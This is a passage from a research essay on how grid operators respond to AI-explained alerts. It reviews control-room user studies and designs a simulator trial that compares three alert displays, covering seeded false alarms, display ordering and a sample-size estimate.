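In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) report experiments with operations engineering staff on the same model grid, using what appears to be the same tool. In 57% of scenarios, staff with the tool made adjustments no larger than those they made without it. In 83%, their adjustments were smaller than the tool's own. This suggests that staff improved on the tool's advice more reliably than they benefited from it. But the experiments compared having advice with having none, so they can't isolate the effect of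 an explanation.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied GridOptions, which the Dutch transmission operator TenneT has tested in a working control room. The tool suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It shows evidence for and against several options, so the operator has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. All eight senior operators who use it completed every step of a guided exercise, though four needed some help. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100.

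That score doesn't measure whether the operators trusted the tool appropriately, because the test included no cases in which the AI gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues propose further tests of this. The excellent ratings for workload and usability came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done well in the exercise.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for critical networks. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators, with simulated cyber-attacks and failures, as well as protocols for measuring trust and workload. A test of explained alerts could use the same scenarios if researchers added false alerts and recorded how operators responded.

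Research on attacks provides even less evidence about operators' decisions. Paul and colleagues present their explanations of falsified solar data as a proof-of-concept simulation, not a user trial. The seven industrial-control practitioners in Fung and colleagues' study rated how useful hypothetical lists would be, but did not have to decide whether an alert was true.

### A trial with true and false alerts

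A simulator trial could settle much of the question by showing grid operators the same alerts with three different displays. Operators would also have their usual control-room screens, so they could check the information they were given.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Probability | Place, time and the calibrated chance that the alert is true |
| Attribution | The same, plus a bar chart of SHAP values |
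| Evidence | The same as the probability display, plus measured and expected values, neighbouring readings, and relay and switching records |

All three displays should include the probability because confidence alone did so well in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should also use the explanations exactly as the software produces them, because removing the misleading ones would mean testing a better product than a company could buy.

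The seeded alerts should include short circuits, failing equipment and attacks, along with false alarms from routine switching, drifting sensors and unfamiliar solar output, some of them with persuasive explanations. The researchers would also add a few events the detector misses, to test whether operators with a convincing display stop watching their other screens.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered each of 20 questions about meals for diabetes first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with one of six kinds of added support. This design shows how a person's answer changes at each step, but the last answer also benefits from extra time to think. In a grid trial, operators could instead use all three displays with a different set of alerts for each, so that no operator would see the same alert twice. The researchers would rotate which set went with which display.

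The order of the displays should vary, because operators learn from earlier alerts. An operator who has just approved a false alert may be stricter with the next several, whatever the display shows. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing experiments for cases where people learn in this way. Comparing operators' responses to the first and last alerts in each session would show whether they had stopped checking carefully and begun to approve or dismiss alerts routinely.

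The main outcomes would be the share of true alerts accepted, the share of false alerts rejected, and the time to a correct decision. An answer after ten minutes could count as wrong. Time needs to be reported alongside accuracy, because an operator who approves every alert without reading it will be fast. Trust and workload would be secondary outcomes.

The trial would need more operators than the existing grid studies had. Suppose operators reject 60% of false alerts with the attribution display and 75% with the evidence display. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 150 independent judgements of false alerts per display. But one operator's judgements are correlated, because some people are stricter than others. With ten false alerts per operator and display, and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor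 of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, to about 285 judgements, which would take 29 operators. TenneT's whole user group was eight, so several companies would have to take part.

With ten true alerts per display as well, each operator would judge 60 alerts. At up to ten minutes each, that could take ten hours, spread over several days. Half of the alerts would be true, far more than in a control room, so the trial would also need a session that imitates a normal shift, perhaps with one true alert after 40 false ones. This would test whether an explanation can stop operators from dismissing a true alert out of habit. But it would give only one result per operator, so if nine out of ten operators caught the event with one display and six out of ten with another, the difference could easily be chance.

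The researchers could run part of the trial during a simulated alarm flood to test the effect of time pressure. If the evidence display helped in quiet periods but not in a flood, a company could shorten it when alarms were frequent. If the attribution display made operators accept more of both true and false alerts, the company could show the bar charts only to the engineers who investigate the next day.
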